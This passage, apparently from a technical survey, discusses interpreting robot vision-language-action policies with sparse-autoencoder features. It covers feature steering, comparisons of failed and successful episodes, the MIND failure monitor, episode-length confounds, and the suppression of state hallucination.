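The clamp is still unnatural because it holds the feature above its recorded maximum at every step. A robot that moves up on every step can't complete a task. The test shows that the feature can control the motion, but not how much the policy relies on the feature at ordinary strengths.

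### Why π0.5 moves the opposite way

In the same test on π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the wrong direction. Without a clamp, 36% of steps went in the +x direction. Clamping a feature named "move +x" lowered this to 6%, while clamping random features gave 48%. The name had passed its test on held-out episodes, so the feature did tend to be active when the policy was about to move in the +x direction.

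Ahmed and colleagues traced the reversal by computing the gradient of the action with respect to the activation at layer 11 of the action expert. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation increases the action fastest. To a first approximation, adding $\beta v_i$ changes the action by

$$\Delta a \approx \beta\, g \cdot v_i$$

where $g$ is the gradient. If $v_i$ points partly against $g$, strengthening the feature reduces the motion.

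Ahmed and colleagues tested nine named features, and all of them pointed against the gradient, with cosine similarities between −0.08 and −0.26. These values are small, but random directions in this layer would typically give only about ±0.03. Linear probes trained on the motion labels also pointed against the gradient. The researchers therefore attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, not to the SAE or to a naming mistake.

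A feature that predicts the motion well can have the opposite effect when steered. For example, suppose an activation contains two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and the network computes the motion as $2p - q$. If $p$ and $q$ are always equal in the recorded episodes, the motion equals $q$, so $q$ predicts it perfectly. But steering that raises $q$ by 1 and leaves $p$ alone breaks this equality and lowers the motion by 1. The gradient shows that something like this happens in π0.5, but not why training produced it.

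The features that pointed most strongly along the gradient were poor predictors. Of the top 20 for +x, 14 had the label "move −x", with a precision of only 0.04 to 0.37, below the 0.9 needed for a name. Clamping one of them moved the arm in the +x direction on every step, compared with 22% of steps for random features, and reduced task success from 100% to zero. Someone searching a heatmap for rows that match the robot's motion would probably overlook these features, even though they control that motion most directly.

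## Comparing traces from successful and failed episodes

Researchers can place the heatmap of a failed episode beside one from a successful attempt at the same task and look for the moment when the rows diverge. This comparison can support three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that a feature's trace differs between successes and failures. The second is that the trace predicts failure, meaning it distinguishes failures from successes before the outcome is decided. The third is that the feature explains the failure, meaning the robot would have acted differently if the feature had been on or off at the right time.

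### A paired timeline

Ahmed and colleagues show two attempts to put a black bowl on a plate, one successful and one failed. For each attempt, they place camera frames above six rows, one for each concept in their invented six-number code. In the failed attempt, the row for "gripper closing next" comes on early, while the rows for "gripper near the bowl" and "bowl grasped" stay off throughout. The row for "arm going down next" switches on and off as the arm hovers above the table.

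The frames show a gripper closing short of the bowl, but they don't show why. The policy might have estimated the bowl's position wrongly, or it might have issued the close command too soon. Ahmed and colleagues favour the second explanation because the "near the bowl" feature never activated. A wrong position estimate would presumably have activated it by mistake.

The frames and the timing of the rows in this figure come from recordings, but the shading, which indicates each feature's strength, is illustrative. The six rows are also a simplification, since a real policy often has several features for one concept.

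They analyse another failure on the same task in more detail. In that episode, no feature for "bowl grasped" ever came on, but one for "bowl lifted" was on from step 60 to step 79. The gripper can't lift a bowl it hasn't grasped, so at least one of these rows didn't match the scene.

A dark row is also weaker evidence than a bright one, because the naming rule requires high precision but very little recall. Before interpreting a dark "near the bowl" row, a researcher should check how often that row lights up in successful approaches. A dark row is informative if it normally lights up in 95 out of 100 of them, but means very little if it lights up in only 40.

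### Differences across many failures

One pair of episodes can't show that a difference is typical. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA for 500 episodes on the ten tasks of LIBERO-10, and 51.6% succeeded. For each SAE feature, they took the 30 episodes with the highest 40-step average strength and counted how many succeeded. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 were failures, spread over four tasks.

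Three other features had 29 failures in their top 30 episodes, but those episodes all came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove. OpenVLA fails that task 88% of the time, so a feature that responded only to the scene would have about 26 failures in its top 30. Feature 480 is better evidence because its top episodes come from several tasks.

The researchers plotted feature 480's trace under camera frames. The trace rises sharply and then stays high while the robot sits almost motionless near the object. To find what came before the stall, they located the largest sustained rise by comparing the median strength over the next 15 steps with the median over the previous 15. In three moka pot failures, the rise came when the gripper reached the middle pot and stayed in contact without carrying it away.

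Feature 480 comes from layer 0, where features mostly reflect the input images, so it may simply respond to how a stalled robot looks. Rogers and colleagues describe such features as markers of the outcome rather than causes of it.

### How MIND turns traces into an alarm

Ahmed and colleagues' monitor, MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), combines many traces into one score. It uses only features whose names passed the rule for choosing them. At each step, it records five numbers per feature:

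- **Activity:** 1 if the feature's strength is above zero on any token, and 0 otherwise.
- **Three running averages:** the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which the feature was on.
- **Switching rate:** how often the feature changed between on and off over the last 16 frames.

The switching rate can distinguish traces that have the same average activation. A feature that is off for eight frames and then on for eight has a 16-frame average of 0.5 and changes once, so its switching rate is 1/16. A feature that flips at every frame has the same average but a switching rate of 1.

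The activity number includes every activation above zero, even those weaker than the level at which the feature's name passed its test, so some of the recorded activity may not match the name.

If $z_t$ is the list of all these numbers at step $t$, the score is

$$s_t = w^\top z_t + w_0$$

Ahmed and colleagues fit the weights $w$ by logistic regression, using frames from successful episodes and frames from failed episodes after the failure began. They date the start of a failure to the last time the robot drops the object or the step by which 90% of successful episodes had reached the stage that the failed episode never reaches, whichever comes first. They leave out earlier frames of failed episodes because the policy may still have been behaving normally.

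The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. The threshold was set so that 5% of the successful episodes used for fitting would trigger the alarm.

Because the score is a weighted sum, it splits exactly into one term per number:

$$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j)$$

Here $\bar{z}_j$ is the average value of number $j$ over successful frames, and $\bar{s}$ is the score of an average successful frame. Summing the terms for all features with the same name gives that concept's contribution.

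In an invented example, the 16-frame average for "gripper closing next" has a weight of 4 and rises from its usual 0.1 to 0.6, which adds 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 to the score. The 64-frame average for "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and is 0 instead of its usual 0.5, which adds −3 × −0.5 = 1.5. If nothing else has changed, the early closing accounts for 57% of the rise and the missing grasp for 43%. A row that stays dark can therefore raise the score almost as much as one that lights up.

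In the failure with the contradictory "bowl lifted" row, the alarm came at step 66, 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper supplied 30% of the evidence, and a forward movement supplied 13%. The largest share, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which indicates that something was unusual but doesn't identify a particular concept.

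When features rise and fall together, refitting the model can shift weight from one to another, which would change the explanation. Ahmed and colleagues checked for this with 20 refits on resampled OpenVLA data. The top concept stayed among the three largest in a median of 90–95% of the refits.

### Detection in simulation and on a robot

For failure detection, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. The table compares MIND with a monitor that uses the full activation. The brackets give the share of successful episodes that set off a false alarm.

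| Test | Named features | Full activation |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| π0.5 on a robot, stove task | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
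| π0.5 on a robot, cup task | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

For π0.5 in simulation, the test set had 77 failures and 88 successes. The difference between the two AUROCs is within their error margins. Halving the false alarms meant flagging about three successful episodes instead of five. MIND also caught 99% of the failures, compared with 95%, and its alarms came a median of 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. The main advantage of the named features is that the name of every input to the score has been tested. But this result came from a tree-based model, not the weighted sum, so its score can't be split exactly into concepts.

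On the physical robot, the error margins for both monitors include chance performance. Ahmed and colleagues think this is because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9–14% of the frames in failed attempts show the failure, compared with 64–66% for OpenVLA. The small number of attempts doesn't seem to be the cause, since OpenVLA monitors trained on equally few episodes still reached a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00.

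The best of several variants detected 8 of 11 stove failures, with 1 false alarm in 8 successes, and reached an AUROC of 0.84. The researchers fixed all the variants in advance, but picking the best one afterwards makes this figure optimistic.

### Longer episodes and late warnings

A successful episode in simulation usually ends when the robot completes the task, while a failed one runs to the step limit. The right-hand part of the failed episode's heatmap therefore has no counterpart in the successful one's, and any feature has more time to reach a high peak in the failed episode.

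In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) predicted failure perfectly (AUROC 1.000) from episode length alone. When they scored only an early part of each episode, the score of a monitor that counted the time since the gripper last moved fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in four detectors. The detectors' AUROCs were 0.84 to 1.00 on whole episodes, but only 0.44 to 0.63 on the first five planning steps, which every episode reached. The lower figures are imprecise because only 14 of the 500 episodes failed. For later steps, Li and colleagues compare only episodes that are still running at the same step, which would also make paired heatmaps fairer.

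Ahmed and colleagues restrict scoring to the opening frames for LingBot-VLA but not for OpenVLA, whose failed episodes also run to the step limit. They show that MIND does more than track episode length, although length could still raise the AUROC. An alarm for episodes that outlast 95% of successful ones would sound 49–158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10–28 for MIND.

Activations still carry some information about the outcome when episode length can't be used to predict it. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, trained linear probes to predict how close an episode was to success, with the target set to zero for failed episodes. The π0.5 probe correctly ordered about 92% of frame pairs matched by task and timestep. Some of these pairs may have contrasted a fast success with a slow one rather than a success with a failure.

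Much of the information about closeness to success is visible in the images. The best π0.5 features explained 74% of the variation in closeness to success on new episodes of familiar tasks, but DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, reached 69%. An accurate probe therefore doesn't show that the policy computes or uses its own chances of success.

A prediction can also come too late to help. Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states from failed episodes and let OpenVLA try again four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the first tested state after which the estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%. Over all held-out frames, their SAE features and the raw activations predicted the outcome about equally well (AUROC 0.81 and 0.80), but the AUROC for the SAE features fell to 0.71 on frames before the point of no return. One alarm setting caught 88% of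 failures in time but flagged 64% of successes, and a stricter setting that reduced this to 14% caught only 33% of failures in time.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) gives another example of a probe that scores well but works poorly as an alarm. When the camera image was partly covered, the probe identified the steps just before failure with an AUROC of 0.972. It had trained on runs with the same tasks and starting positions, which made the test easier. Even on uncovered images, it produced an average of 3.32 warnings per episode.

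### Naming what went wrong

MIND is much worse at identifying the type of a failure than at detecting one. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives a written record of which concepts were active and when, along with the alarm and its main contributors, and writes a short diagnosis.

On OpenVLA, 85–89% of the language model's answers about the grasp, hold, placement and motion matched that record. But its failure category matched the simulator's for only 15 of 48 failures. A simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right, so the language model isn't the main limitation. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the phases that distinguish the types of failure.

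On the robot's stove task, all 11 failures involved putting a lid on a pot. The hand hid the lid in three of them, so the researchers could score only eight. The diagnosis was right for three of those eight.

The main confusion was between never grasping the lid and grasping it but failing to place it. Features named for holding the lid fired briefly in attempts where the hand never held it, so the record contained a short "holding" interval with no placement after it, as it would if the robot had grasped the lid but failed to place it.

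Some of these firings may be ordinary errors, which add up when several features share a name. When Ahmed and colleagues kept only the best feature for each concept, the number of correct diagnoses rose from one to three. Requiring "holding" to last for a minimum time might also help, but could miss short grasps. Alternatively, the feature may have been working properly, and the policy may have briefly represented a grasp that hadn't happened.

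### Acting as if a grasp had succeeded

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, study robots that carry on as if a failed step had worked. They call this state hallucination and define three kinds by what the robot does:

- **Grasp:** the gripper closes in empty space without touching the object.
- **Transport:** after a failed grasp, the closed gripper travels toward the destination without the object.
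- **Place:** the gripper opens at the destination with nothing in it.

A grasp that touches the object but slips doesn't count as hallucination. Hallucination doesn't always end in failure. OpenVLA hallucinated in 70% of its simulated rollouts, including 10% in which it still completed the task.

To find related features, Lee and colleagues encode each image token separately and divide the image into regions such as the gripper, the target object and the background. At every timestep, they average a feature's strength over the tokens in each region, which gives the feature one trace per region.

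They take the peak of each regional trace and average the peaks over three groups of rollouts: failures with hallucination ($H$), other failures ($F$) and successes without hallucination ($C$). The basic association score is

$$s^{\text{hall}} = H - \tfrac{1}{2}(C + F)$$

The score used to choose which features to suppress adds two further comparisons and simplifies to $2.5H - 1.5C - F$, where $H$, $C$ and $F$ are a feature's average peaks in hallucinated failures, successes and other failures. A feature with averages of 0.6 in hallucinated failures, 0.1 in successes and 0.3 in other failures scores 1.05. If its average in other failures were also 0.6, it would still score 0.75, so a feature that signals failure in general can rank highly.

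In the examples, the trace of a hallucination feature stays low in successful rollouts and rises around the empty grasp or carry in failed ones. This pattern recurs across tasks and scenes, which supports the claim that the traces differ but doesn't show that the policy falsely believes it is holding something. The features might correctly represent a closed, empty gripper, which is rare in successful rollouts.

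The selection method also makes a false belief harder to find. If the policy mistakenly represented an object as held, the feature for "object held" should be active during an empty carry, just as it is during a real one. But the score penalises features that are strong in successes. The robot's lid-holding features are better candidates, because Ahmed and colleagues named them for actually holding the lid and then saw them activate when the robot wasn't holding it.

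Lee and colleagues suppressed the hallucination features by retraining the policy rather than switching them off while it ran. The training penalised the five highest-ranked pairs of region and feature on hallucinated failures and rewarded five success-related pairs on successful rollouts. They tested OpenVLA on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with visual disturbances, and π0.5 in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa.

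| Policy | Rollouts with hallucination, before → after | Successes without hallucination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.0% → 44.0% | 16.0% → 52.0% |
| π0.5 | 40.0% → 22.9% | 39.0% → 52.4% |
| Average | 55.0% → 33.5% | 27.5% → 52.2% |

Over 50 rollouts on a physical robot, the share of successes without hallucination rose by 20 percentage points.

Suppression seems to account for most of the improvement. Without the reward for success features, hallucination still fell to 36.8% and successes without hallucination rose to 48.3%. The choice of features also mattered, since hallucination fell only to 45.8% when Lee and colleagues chose them from activations averaged over the whole image.

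These results are stronger evidence than a difference in traces, because acting on the chosen features changed the robot's behavior in the expected direction. But retraining can also alter many other parts of the policy. Repeating the retraining with randomly chosen features would show how much of the gain came from the chosen features and how much from further training on labelled successes and failures.

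Mahato and Ren argue that after finding a feature on one set of tasks, researchers should also test its causal effect on others. Changing the feature there should have the predicted effect on actions and outcomes, with the usual random and equal-size controls. For state hallucination, researchers could zero an "object held" feature while the robot carries nothing and check whether the robot goes back for the object.
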